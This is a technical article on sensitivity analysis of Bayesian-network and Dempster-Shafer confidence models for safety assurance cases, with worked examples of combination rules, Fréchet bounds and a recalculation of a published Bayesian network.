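# Sensitivity analysis of Bayesian-network and Dempster-Shafer confidence models for assurance cases

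## Putting numbers on a safety argument and testing which ones matter

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When that property is safety, it is usually called a safety case. Operators of railways, oil platforms and military equipment write safety cases, as do car makers and some medical device manufacturers, and researchers have recently drafted them for advanced AI systems. The practice has its roots in 1970s Britain. According to Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a UK committee on workplace safety observed that detailed rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date before or shortly after they took effect. Britain responded by making operators assess their own risks, choose suitable controls and revisit both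 as circumstances changed.

Someone has to read the safety argument and decide whether to believe it. A long argument may have several hundred parts, and a reader easily loses track of which ones matter most. Some researchers therefore assign a number to each piece of evidence and each reasoning step, and calculate from these how much confidence the conclusion deserves. They then do a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to find which evidence the conclusion depends on most.

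### A small argument and its parts

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) starts from a half-page argument. Its conclusion, the top claim, is "The system is safe". Two subclaims support it: the developers have eliminated hazard A, and they have eliminated hazard B. Two pieces of evidence support the first subclaim, and one supports the second. The pieces of evidence are leaves, which are nodes at the bottom of the argument whose confidence somebody assigns from data or by judgment. An assumption can also be a leaf.

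The step from the two subclaims to the top claim relies on a rule that the diagram leaves out, roughly that a system without hazards is safe. The rule supports the top claim only if A and B are the only hazards. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write such conditions into the argument as side-claims, which must hold for a reasoning step to be sound. For example, a side-claim might state that the hazard list is complete, or that the testers measured coverage on the compiled program rather than its source code. In Bloomfield and Rushby's experience, these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. Stating them explicitly also matters for later calculations, because an analyst can vary only the numbers that have been recorded. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step might be wrong, for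 instance that the test results belong to an earlier version of the software.

Engineers commonly draw these arguments in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation shows claims as goals, ways of arguing as strategies and evidence as solutions. Diemert and Weber (2026) describe it as the most widely adopted notation in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. Claims, Arguments, Evidence uses the three kinds of node it is named after, and its argument nodes explain how the material below supports the claim above. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that a Goal Structuring Notation diagram shows the structure of the reasoning but generally comes with no rule for deriving confidence from it. The numbers come from a second model that the analyst builds on top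 of the diagram.

### Confidence in a claim, and probability inside it

Confidence in a claim is the subjective probability that the claim is true. Doubt is one minus confidence.

Some claims include a probability, which is easy to confuse with the assessors' confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), has the example "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines". Three nines means that the system works at least 999 times in 1,000. The 95% is how confident the assessors are in the claim about reliability, and more successful testing can raise it to 99% without changing the system or the claim. On the same evidence, they would be less confident that the reliability is better than four nines.

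Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability internal when it is part of the claim and external when it expresses belief in the claim. Most published schemes for scoring assurance cases use external probabilities, and a sensitivity analysis varies these probabilities.

### Bayesian networks and the noisy functions

A Bayesian network, or Bayesian belief network, is a graph of uncertain variables. Arrows point to each variable from its parents, and a table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. Gattani (2023), in *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases*, gives the example of a lawn that a sprinkler or rain can wet. In the table for the grass, the probability that it is wet is 0.99 with both sprinkler and rain, 0.9 with only the sprinkler, 0.8 with only rain, and 0 with neither. Once every variable has its table, software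 can calculate forwards, from the weather to the probability that the grass is wet, or backwards, from wet grass to the probability that it rained.

To model an assurance case, the analyst makes each claim and each leaf a variable and draws arrows between them, usually from the evidence up to the claims. The evidence is then a "parent" in the network, although people who draw arguments call it a child of the claim. The analyst supplies probabilities for the leaves and conditional probability tables for the other variables, and the software calculates the probability of the top claim. Leaving out an arrow between two variables is also a judgment that neither directly influences the other.

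The tables are the awkward part. A claim with ten subclaims needs 1,024 rows, and no expert has a considered opinion on each of them. Noisy functions fill in the table from a handful of numbers. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, set out two of them. Noisy-OR suits items that each support the claim on their own:

$$P = 1 - (1-k)\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - x_i v_i)$$

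Here $x_i$ is the confidence in item $i$, and $v_i$ is its link strength, meaning how strongly the item would support the claim if the item were sound. The leakage, $k$, is the confidence the claim would deserve without any of the items. Item $i$ fails to establish the claim with probability $1 - x_i v_i$. The claim goes unsupported only if every item fails, so the formula multiplies these probabilities, which assumes the failures are independent. In Gattani's lawn example, link strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 with no leakage reproduce three of the table's four rows exactly and give 0.98 for the fourth, where the table has 0.99.

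Noisy-AND suits items that the claim needs all at once:

$$P = (1-k)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - (1-x_i)\,v_i\bigr)$$

Leakage now means the doubt that remains when every item is certain. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a claim that the developers have adequately mitigated the system's hazards, which requires that they have identified all the hazards and mitigated each one. With leakage set to 0.1, confidence in the claim cannot exceed 0.9 however good the evidence becomes. Link strength also changes meaning and becomes the share of the claim's confidence that is lost when an item has no support. Confidence in the claim falls to zero if that item has a link strength of 1, but four-fifths of it remains if the link strength is 0.2.

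Each of these functions is a combination rule, a formula that turns confidence in subclaims into confidence in the claim above them. Many other rules exist, including several from Dempster-Shafer theory, which divides the support for a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

Even with the noisy shorthand, an argument requires many judgments. For a reasoning step with $n$ supporting items, Diemert and Weber count $n + 2$ decisions: which function, what leakage, and a link strength for each item. With the leaves included, an argument of about 350 nodes, close to the average of six published cases, needs 971 decisions in the worst case. If software supplies defaults for most steps, the count drops to 480, which they estimate would take 14 hours. That estimate is rough because it assumes five minutes for each leaf and thirty seconds for every other decision. Few people will choose hundreds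 of probabilities with equal care, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a tool can easily turn "about 80%" and "about 70%" into 73.3662625%. A reliable way to find the few numbers that matter would be very useful.

### Slope, gain, loss and swing

There are several ways to measure how much an input or node matters to confidence in the top claim. The slope is the rate at which that confidence changes with a small change in one input. The gain is how much it would rise if one node became certain, and the loss is how much it would fall if one node gave no support. The swing is how much it changes as one input moves across its plausible range.

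Under noisy-OR and noisy-AND, if each leaf appears only once in the tree, top-claim confidence is a straight-line function of the confidence in any one leaf. If a leaf has confidence $x$, the gain from raising that confidence to 1 is the line's slope × $(1 - x)$, and the loss from lowering it to 0 is the slope × $x$. The gain and loss are equal when $x$ is 0.5, and the loss is nine times the gain when $x$ is 0.9.

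Gain and loss can therefore rank the same evidence very differently. An engineer needs the gain to see where more work would help, while a regulator needs the loss to see what the conclusion depends on. Strong evidence has little room for improvement, so it will rank near the bottom by gain even when the whole case depends on it.

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, suggest that analysts either work first on the inputs that could raise confidence most or protect those whose confidence must never drop. In their example, two items independently support a claim. The stronger has a confidence of 0.8 and a link strength of 0.9, the weaker has 0.7 for each, and the noisy-OR formula gives a confidence of 0.857 in the claim. Lowering the stronger item's confidence to 0 reduces this to 0.49, a loss of 0.37, while raising it to 1 gives 0.949,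 a gain of 0.09. They plot these ranges as a tornado graph, which has one bar per input and the longest bar at the top. Each bar shows how confidence in the claim changes as one input varies from 0 to 1, a wider range than most experts would call plausible. They acknowledge that the graph does not show what happens when two inputs fall together or which input would be easiest to improve.

### A proof and a set of tests

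Hobbs and colleagues illustrate their own method with the claim that a complex algorithm is correct. Two independent items of evidence support the claim. One is the results of dynamic tests, in which engineers run the algorithm and check what it does, and the other is a formal mathematical proof of correctness. Hobbs and colleagues are 90% confident that the engineers ran and recorded the tests properly, but give the tests a link strength of only 17% because no finite amount of testing is likely to cover everything the algorithm can do. Their confidence in the proof is 50% because no expert has checked it yet, but its link strength is 100% because a correct proof would establish the claim.

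Assume a leakage of zero, so that these two items are the only reason to believe the claim. Noisy-OR then gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.9 \times 0.17)(1 - 0.5 \times 1) = 1 - 0.847 \times 0.5 \approx 0.58$$

and the sensitivity measures follow by changing one input at a time.

| Item | Slope | Top confidence if certain | Gain | Top confidence if no support | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 0.847 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.153 | 0.42 |
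| Dynamic tests | 0.085 | 0.585 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The proof offers about fifty times the gain of the tests. It also has the larger swing. If the plausible range is 0.3 to 0.7 for the proof and 0.8 to 0.95 for the tests, the proof moves the top claim by 0.34 and the tests move it by 0.01. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that time would be better spent on the proof than on more dynamic testing, and these numbers support that conclusion.

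If an expert reviews the proof and confidence in it rises to 0.99, top-claim confidence also rises to 0.99. The gain from the proof falls from 0.42 to less than 0.01, while its loss doubles to 0.84. An analyst who looked only at gains would conclude that almost nothing was left to do about the proof, and would miss that the case now depends on it almost entirely.

### Two ways of giving no support

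In this calculation, removing the tests leaves a confidence of 0.5. That is reasonable if nobody ran the tests or the records turn out to be worthless, but it is far too high if the algorithm failed the tests. A failure is evidence against the claim, so confidence should drop well below 0.5 whatever people think of the proof. The noisy-OR formula cannot represent this because the lowest value an item can take is zero, which means only that the item contributes nothing.

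Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of Harry, who is supposedly a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry was actually born in London, the premise is false and the argument fails, but he may well still be British. Proof that he had renounced his citizenship would show that the conclusion itself is false.

A full Bayesian network can represent both missing evidence and failed evidence, and the two reduce confidence by very different amounts. In a small network that Bloomfield and Rushby build for software testing, the probability that the system is correct is 99.49% if it passes its tests and 59.21% if it fails them. Their inputs imply a probability of 98.51% if no tests are run. Compared with passing, having no tests therefore lowers the probability by about one percentage point, while failing them lowers it by about forty. Bloomfield and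 Rushby say they plucked the inputs from the air, so the sizes mean little, but the gap between the two readings of "no support" does not depend on unusual assumptions. Guiochet and colleagues rule out the harsher reading at the start by assuming that evidence may be uncertain but never false.

How much confidence is lost without a piece of evidence depends heavily on what people believed before it arrived. Goodenough and colleagues imagine a program with four blocks of code, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a gross error. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is already 0.996. One successful test that exercises three of the blocks raises it to 0.999. They think this describes the test's contribution poorly and prefer to count reasons for doubt, of which the test has removed three out of four. Their complaint has some force, since a sensitivity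 analysis would rank the only test in the case as nearly irrelevant. But if the one-in-a-thousand figure is well founded, the test did add little. The error rate is the number that deserves scrutiny, and changing the test result alone would not reveal that.

### The system or the model

In the worked example, every measure ranks the proof first, as an experienced engineer would expect for an unreviewed proof. If the link strength of the tests rises from 17% to 60% and everything else stays the same, top-claim confidence becomes 0.77. The proof still has the larger gain, 0.23 against 0.03 for the tests, but the tests now have the larger loss, 0.27 against 0.23 for the proof, so the conclusion now depends most on the tests. The switch comes at a link strength of about 56%. It results only from a different opinion about how much testing can establish, with no change to the algorithm, no repeated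 tests and no further review of the proof.

Hobbs and colleagues know that such numbers are shaky, so they treat them as starting points to manipulate, and they compare ratios of confidence instead of absolute values. This deals with the spurious decimals but does not prevent a change of order like the one above. Bloomfield and Rushby also care more about how the values relate to each other than about the values themselves, and they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound.

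Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed techniques and found that the proposers had usually offered a worked example with a plausible result, and seldom a controlled experiment or a historical study. When they altered some of those examples, they got results that nobody would accept. They were criticizing the calculated confidence, but the same doubt applies to a sensitivity ranking, because an author may have chosen the example for its sensible-looking answer. The node flagged in a published case may therefore reflect how somebody built the model rather than the system itself.

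## Three subclaims under different combination rules

In the example of the proof and the tests, a new opinion about one link strength changed which item the conclusion depended on most. Changing the combination rule can have the same effect, even when every input stays the same. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report on quantifying confidence, assessors have confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in a claim's three subclaims (here A, B and C). If that claim is the top claim, seven rules give it confidences ranging from 0.55 to 0.997.

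### What each rule assumes

In logic, a claim follows from its subclaims only if all of them are true, whatever they are about. Bloomfield and Rushby think that confidence should also reflect why the argument has several subclaims, which may deal with different hazards, address the same concern in different ways, or describe successive steps of a procedure. Each subclaim rules out some of the scenarios in which the claim would be false, and the right combination rule depends on how much these sets of scenarios overlap.

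Sum of doubts is the most cautious rule. It adds the doubts about the three subclaims, 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.45, which leaves a confidence of 0.55. The rule treats every subclaim as necessary and needs no assumption about how the subclaims depend on each other, because it covers the worst case, in which no two subclaims fail together and their doubts add up in full. The confidence product also treats every subclaim as necessary, but assumes that they are independent, and gives 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. This is the noisy-AND function with no leakage and every link strength set to 1.

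Some claims hold only if several things go right in sequence, such as detecting a problem with an AI system and then taking the system offline. For these claims, the conditional chain multiplies confidence in A, confidence in B if A is true, and confidence in C if A and B are both true. Bloomfield and Rushby choose 0.89 and 0.95 for the two conditional values, which gives 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761.

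The product of doubts suits subclaims that support the same claim in different ways. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing and static analysis (examining the code without running it) can both support the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. The rule is noisy-OR with no leakage and every link strength set to 1, so it assumes the methods fail independently. For A, B and C, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003, so confidence is 0.997.

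If A eliminates every scenario that B and C eliminate, B and C add nothing and the result is the maximum, 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this rule except as a conservative limit when nobody can justify assuming independence.

Averages apply when the subclaims divide the risk between them, each covering its own hazard, component or operating condition. The confidence in each subclaim then refers only to its own share. With equal shares, the mean is 0.85. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the weighted average is 0.865. (Bloomfield and Rushby's printed formula swaps the confidences of B and C, which would give 0.86, but their result matches the correct order.)

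### The slopes

Bloomfield and Rushby give only the resulting confidences. The slopes in the following table come from differentiating each of their formulas. For the conditional chain, the slopes for B and C are with respect to their conditional values.

| Rule | Top-claim confidence | Slope for A (0.9) | Slope for B (0.85) | Slope for C (0.8) | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
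| Confidence product | 0.612 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.765 | C |
| Conditional chain | 0.761 | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.801 | B |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Tie |
| Weighted average | 0.865 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Product of doubts | 0.997 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.015 | A |

Each of the three subclaims comes first under at least one rule. The confidence product and the product of doubts give exactly opposite orders, and a little algebra shows that they always will. If $T$ is confidence in the top claim and $c_i$ is confidence in subclaim $i$, the slopes are

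$$\text{confidence product: } \frac{\partial T}{\partial c_i} = \frac{T}{c_i} \qquad\qquad \text{product of doubts: } \frac{\partial T}{\partial c_i} = \frac{1-T}{1-c_i}$$

Within each rule, the numerator is the same for every subclaim, so only $c_i$ affects the ranking. The slope is highest for the subclaim with the lowest confidence under the confidence product, and for the one with the highest confidence under the product of doubts. An analyst using either rule can therefore identify the top-ranked subclaim from the inputs without calculating the slopes.

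Reliability engineers call this slope the Birnbaum measure, after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. In *Component Importance*, Rausand calculates it for components in series, where the system needs all of them, and in parallel, where any one is enough. The least reliable component has the highest slope in series, and the most reliable one does in parallel. Rausand suggests calculating the slopes from rough estimates, then spending most of the time on getting better data for the components that matter most. This is sensible for a system of pumps, because an engineer can see from the pipes whether two pumps are in series or in parallel. In an assurance case, somebody has to judge how the subclaims combine, and a wrong judgment will send the extra effort to the wrong subclaim.

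Rausand also points out that a component's slope does not depend on its own reliability. If the confidence in C should be 0.5 rather than 0.8, its slope under the confidence product stays at 0.765, while the slopes for A and B fall to 0.425 and 0.45. A mistake about one subclaim's confidence therefore distorts the slopes of all the others.

C has the lowest confidence of the three, but the conditional chain ranks it last because confidence in C rises to 0.95 when A and B are true. About 0.16 of the 0.2 doubt about C comes from scenarios in which A or B is false, where the top claim fails whether or not C is true. Only C is false in the remaining 0.04. The confidence product would rank C first for the same argument.

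Under a weighted average, the slopes are the weights, so the analyst gets back the numbers they put in. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example with two hazards, 60% of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30% from hazard 2 alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. The subclaim about everything else has the lowest confidence and also the lowest slope, 0.1, because the analyst assigned it a tenth of the risk. That share may be correct, but only an argument about how the risk is divided can settle whether it is.

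The plain mean also has weights, which depend on how many subclaims the author happened to write. Graydon and Holloway take two subclaims with confidence 95% and 50%, whose mean is 72.5%, and replace the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each. The mean rises to 90.9%, and the slope for the weak subclaim drops from 1/2 to 1/11. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because a real argument divides naturally and confidence in the smaller pieces would change too. Explicit weights are a better answer, because if the ten pieces share the original subclaim's half of the risk, each has a weight of 0.05 and the average stays at 72.5%.

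The slopes for the maximum are misleading in another way. B has a slope of zero because A remains the largest after a small change in B. Yet if B became certain, top-claim confidence would rise from 0.9 to 1, as it would if A became certain. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, warn that a derivative describes only local sensitivity and is most useful when the uncertainty about an input is small. Subjective confidence in a safety claim is rarely that precise, so gain, loss and swing deserve at least as much attention as the slope.

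### Gain and loss

The same three subclaims have the following gains and losses under the confidence product and the product of doubts.

| Subclaim | Gain, confidence product | Loss, confidence product | Gain, product of doubts | Loss, product of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 0.068 | 0.612 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| B (0.85) | 0.108 | 0.612 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| C (0.8) | 0.153 | 0.612 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

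Under the confidence product, losing any subclaim reduces top-claim confidence to zero, so a regulator learns from the losses only that the conclusion depends on every subclaim. The gains differ, and the largest comes from making C, the weakest subclaim, certain. Under the product of doubts, making any one subclaim certain makes the top claim certain too, so the gains are all equal and only the losses distinguish between subclaims.

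The sum-of-doubts rule gives the three subclaims equal slopes but unequal gains, because each gain equals the doubt about that subclaim (0.1, 0.15 and 0.2). Every loss is total, meaning that top-claim confidence falls to zero, and this happens before confidence in the subclaim itself reaches zero. For example, it happens when confidence in A falls to 0.35 and the others stay the same.

Under the product of doubts, removing a subclaim lowers confidence only slightly but multiplies doubt several times. Without A, top-claim doubt rises tenfold, from 0.003 to 0.03. Without B it rises about sevenfold, and without C fivefold. Reliability engineers call this ratio the risk achievement worth, and Rausand recommends it for judging the effect of removing a safety feature. For a system whose failure could kill people, the tenfold increase in doubt is more useful to know than the 0.027 fall in confidence.

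### The side-claim about independence

A reasoning step can also have a side-claim, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. In their example of unreachable code, confidence is 95% for testing and 90% for static analysis. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The side-claim is that the two methods are sufficiently diverse and independent. With 90% confidence in the side-claim, confidence in the parent claim is 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.5%.

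The slope is 0.995 for the side-claim, 0.09 for testing and 0.045 for static analysis. A sensitivity analysis that includes the side-claim ranks it first, with a slope about eleven times that of testing. If the analyst leaves it out, testing comes first and the results do not show that the calculation relies on independence.

However, the multiplication makes the side-claim look more important than it is. Testing alone justified 95% confidence, so adding static analysis appears to make the claim less credible. Bloomfield and Rushby take the low result as a sign that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But multiplying by 0.9 assumes that the claim has no support if the methods are not independent. Even if they overlapped completely, testing would still support the claim with 95% confidence. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. The slope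 for the side-claim then drops from 0.995 to 0.045, and testing has the highest slope, 0.19. Multiplying makes sense for a side-claim whose failure would leave the argument without support, such as the claim that the engineers tested the right program.

### Why two of the rules lost their place

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby offered only the confidence product and the sum of doubts. They did not regard either as correct, but they expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the two. For A, B and C, that range is 0.55 to 0.612. The other five results in their later report are all above 0.612.

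Both rules give very low confidence for large arguments. In the 2022 report's example, every claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, and everything at the bottom has 99% confidence. Under the confidence product, confidence is 0.96 one level up, 0.85 at the second level, 0.52 at the third and less than 0.08 at the fourth, where the claim rests on 256 leaves. Under sum of doubts, confidence reaches zero at the fourth level. Bloomfield and Rushby asked how modern aircraft could have such good safety records if calculations like these were right. Part of their answer was that a generic formula leaves out aircraft's redundant systems and the controllers that correct small errors within a few cycles.

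Under both rules, top-claim confidence also does not depend on how the argument is structured. If an analyst uses the confidence product at every step, top-claim confidence is the product of the confidence in all the leaves. The slope for each leaf is then top-claim confidence divided by confidence in that leaf. Sensitivity analysis is therefore almost pointless, because it only ranks the leaves from least to most certain, which an analyst could do without the argument. Sum of doubts is even less informative, since every leaf has a slope of 1 until top-claim confidence reaches zero.

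For these reasons Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, although they still consider the product exactly right for a conditional chain. They keep both as supplementary checks because both react strongly to a weak subclaim and to a large number of subclaims. If confidence in C falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the confidence product halves, from 0.612 to 0.306, and the sum-of-doubts result falls from 0.55 to 0.15. The mean falls only from 0.85 to 0.72, and the product of doubts hardly changes, going from 0.997 to 0.991. Bloomfield and Rushby expect reviewers to reject such a weak subclaim when they check the logic, before any calculation. But reviewers may miss it, and the extra check takes little effort. The check is best used to flag arguments for closer review, since a low score may only mean that the argument is long.

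### Dependence as an input

Every rule in the table rests on an assumption about how the subclaims depend on each other, even if that assumption is only the worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much this can matter with an example of two diverse subclaims, each with a confidence of 49%. The product of doubts gives 74% for the claim they support. The right answer is 49% if the subclaims overlap completely, so that both eliminate the same scenarios, and 98% if they do not overlap at all.

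These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ P(\text{both})\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

$$\max(a,b)\ \le\ P(\text{at least one})\ \le\ \min(1,\ a+b)$$

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces the bounds to George Boole in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet in 1935. Fréchet proved that no tighter bounds are possible without some information about dependence. The probability of at least one event is $a + b$ minus the probability of both, and it cannot exceed 1, so the probability of both must be at least $a + b - 1$. The probability of both also cannot exceed the smaller of $a$ and $b$.

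The bounds extend to any number of events. For A, B and C, confidence lies between 0.55 and 0.8 if the claim needs all three subclaims, and between 0.9 and 1 if any one is enough. The two ranges can share at most one point, because the first ends at the lowest subclaim confidence and the second starts at the highest. Analysts should therefore settle whether the claim needs all its subclaims before they argue about dependence, because no degree of dependence can make up for getting this wrong.

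Once they have settled it, dependence between subclaims can matter almost as much as the confidence in any one of them. In the 49% example, raising one subclaim's confidence from 0 to 1 while assuming independence moves the result from 0.49 to 1, a change of 0.51. Changing only the overlap, from complete to none, moves the result by 0.49. An analyst who varies only the confidence in each subclaim will miss this effect.

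The full range is often too wide, because people usually know something about the direction of the dependence. Ferson and colleagues give the example of components with similar manufacturing and repair histories, which are more likely to fail together than independent components. If the two 49% subclaims can only be positively dependent, the range narrows to 49–74%. The independent result of 74% is then the best case, although an analyst might easily report it as the central estimate.

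Positive dependence has the opposite effect when a claim needs both subclaims. Independence would then give 24% confidence, and positive dependence could raise this to 49%, because the subclaims tend to be true together. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby mention a system that must keep its tasks separate in both time and memory. The same operating-system kernel may enforce both requirements. If the kernel works, both subclaims are probably true, so multiplying their confidences counts the same doubt twice. If the subclaims were instead alternative reasons to believe one claim, ignoring the shared kernel would make the combined confidence too high.

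Bloomfield and Rushby say that independence has more opportunity to fail when confidence in the subclaims is low. This is true in absolute terms. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, combined confidence can only range from 95% to 100%, and it is 99.5% under independence. But complete overlap would increase the doubt tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, whereas in the 49% example it would only double it, from 26% to 51%. Where a small doubt concerns a very serious accident, the independence assumption needs more scrutiny when the subclaims are strong.

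One way to vary dependence is to give it a number. Ferson and colleagues describe a formula that uses a correlation $r$ between two events:

$$P(\text{both}) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

For the two 49% subclaims, confidence in the claim is then about $0.74 - 0.25r$. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 74% to about 61%. The slope for the correlation is −0.25, and an analyst can add a bar for it to a tornado graph alongside the subclaims. The analyst should choose its range carefully, because not every correlation between −1 and 1 is possible. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, Ferson and colleagues calculate that $r$ must lie between −0.339 and 0.831, and setting it to −1 gives a negative probability.

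Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a simpler "what if" exercise, in which the analyst tries the independent, overlapping and separate cases and investigates further if the results differ significantly. For steps with more complicated dependencies, they recommend a Bayesian network. Software cannot generate a suitable network from the argument diagram, because the diagram does not show how the subclaims depend on each other. Someone who understands the system has to work out those dependencies and draw the arrows.

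## Bayesian networks for software that has been tested and verified

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate such a network with a small example, the claim that software is correct because it passed its tests. Testing needs an oracle, which decides whether each test output is right. Engineers usually derive the oracle from the specification, which states what the software should do. A mistake in the specification can therefore lead to both faulty software and an oracle that accepts the fault.

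The argument diagram does not show this connection. Its top claim rests on three subclaims: the specification is correct (99% confidence), the oracle is correct (92%) and the software passed its tests (97%). The mean is 96%, but this calculation treats the three as independent.

### Five variables and their tables

The network has five variables, each with two states. The specification is correct or wrong, and its testability is high or low. Testability is how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it matches what people wanted. The system and the oracle are each correct or wrong, and the tests pass or fail. Arrows run from the specification to its testability, the system and the oracle; from testability to the oracle; and from the system and the oracle to the test result.

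The specification has no parents, so it needs only one number, a 99% probability of being correct. The next three variables depend on it as follows.

| Probability that | If the specification is correct | If the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| testability is high | 95% | 20% |
| the system is correct | 99% | 50% |
| the oracle is correct, with high testability | 99% | 2% |
| the oracle is correct, with low testability | 70% | 1% |

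The last table gives the probability that the tests pass.

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

Before any tests, the system is correct with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 98.51%. If nobody has assessed testability, the oracle is correct with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 97.55% when the specification is correct, and 1.2% when it is wrong. (In a simpler version without testability, Bloomfield and Rushby use 95% and 2%, but their reported results come from the full network.)

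### One entry that does not fit

Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system passes its tests with probability 33.07%, but this cannot follow from their table. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time under a correct oracle and 30% of the time under a bad one, so its overall chance of passing must lie between 5% and 30%. Recalculating with the printed tables gives 13.70%.

Changing the last entry in the table from 30% to 30/35, or about 86%, reproduces all the reported results. Somebody may have typed 30 for passing but left 5 for failing, and the software then rescaled the two values to add up to 1.

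| | Reported | Recalculated from the printed tables |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system passes | 98.53% | 98.53% |
| Incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.70% |
| System is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.79% |
| System is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 52.96% |
| *With high testability:* | | |
| Incorrect system passes | 13.33% | 7.58% |
| System is correct, given a pass | 99.85% | 99.91% |
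| System is correct, given a failure | 36.33% | 34.86% |

Going from 99.49% to 99.79% more than halves the doubt, from 0.51% to 0.21%. The entry also affects how strong the test evidence is. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that passing the tests is rather weak evidence. Their reported figures make a correct system three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, but the printed tables make it seven times as likely.

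Bloomfield and Rushby chose their probabilities only for illustration, so the mismatch does not damage their argument, but a similar mismatch might damage a real assurance case. The wrong result looks as reasonable as the right one, and a reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing 33.07% with the largest table entry it could have come from. A reviewer can check in a minute, without software, that each calculated probability lies within the range of the table entries used to calculate it.

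### Finding a testable specification or making one

Requiring high testability before testing begins improves every result in the table. Bloomfield and Rushby introduce the requirement because the quality of an oracle is hard to inspect directly, and a testable specification should lead to a better oracle. They suggest that similar reasoning may explain parts of DO-178C, the software guidelines for civil aircraft, that call for each low-level requirement to be verifiable.

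In the network, however, the better oracle accounts for very little of the improvement. With the printed tables, the requirement reduces doubt after a pass from 0.210% to 0.085%. If engineers instead rewrote every specification to be highly testable but corrected none of its mistakes, the oracle would improve just as much, but doubt would fall only to 0.204%.

The rest of the improvement comes from selection. Only 20% of wrong specifications have high testability, against 95% of correct ones, so the requirement rejects most of the wrong ones. Of the remaining specifications, 0.21% are wrong, compared with 1% before selection.

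The gain from a node in a Bayesian network can have two values, depending on whether somebody finds the node in its good state or puts it there. Network software gives the first value, the selection figure, by default, because the analyst enters "testability is high" as an observation. A regulator deciding which specifications to accept needs that figure, but an engineer deciding whether rewriting a specification is worth the effort needs the second.

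### Changing one table entry

A one-way sensitivity analysis changes a single table entry and recalculates the output. If $x$ is the entry, the output always has the form

$$f(x) = \frac{c_1x + c_2}{c_3x + c_4}$$

where the constants depend on the other entries. The reason is that a network gives each complete scenario a probability by multiplying one entry from each variable's table. Any particular entry appears at most once in each product, so adding up scenarios gives a straight-line function of that entry. The probability of a correct system given a pass is one such sum divided by another. If the analyst has observed nothing, the denominator is 1 and the whole function is a straight line.

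For the entry that caused the trouble above, the doubt that remains after a pass is

$$\text{doubt}(x) = \frac{0.000486 + 0.005183x}{0.97111 + 0.005183x}$$

This gives a doubt of 0.21% at $x = 0.3$ and 0.51% at $x = 30/35$. Even if a bad oracle passed every incorrect system, doubt would be only 0.58%. Doubt rises almost linearly with $x$ because passing is so common that $x$ barely changes the denominator.

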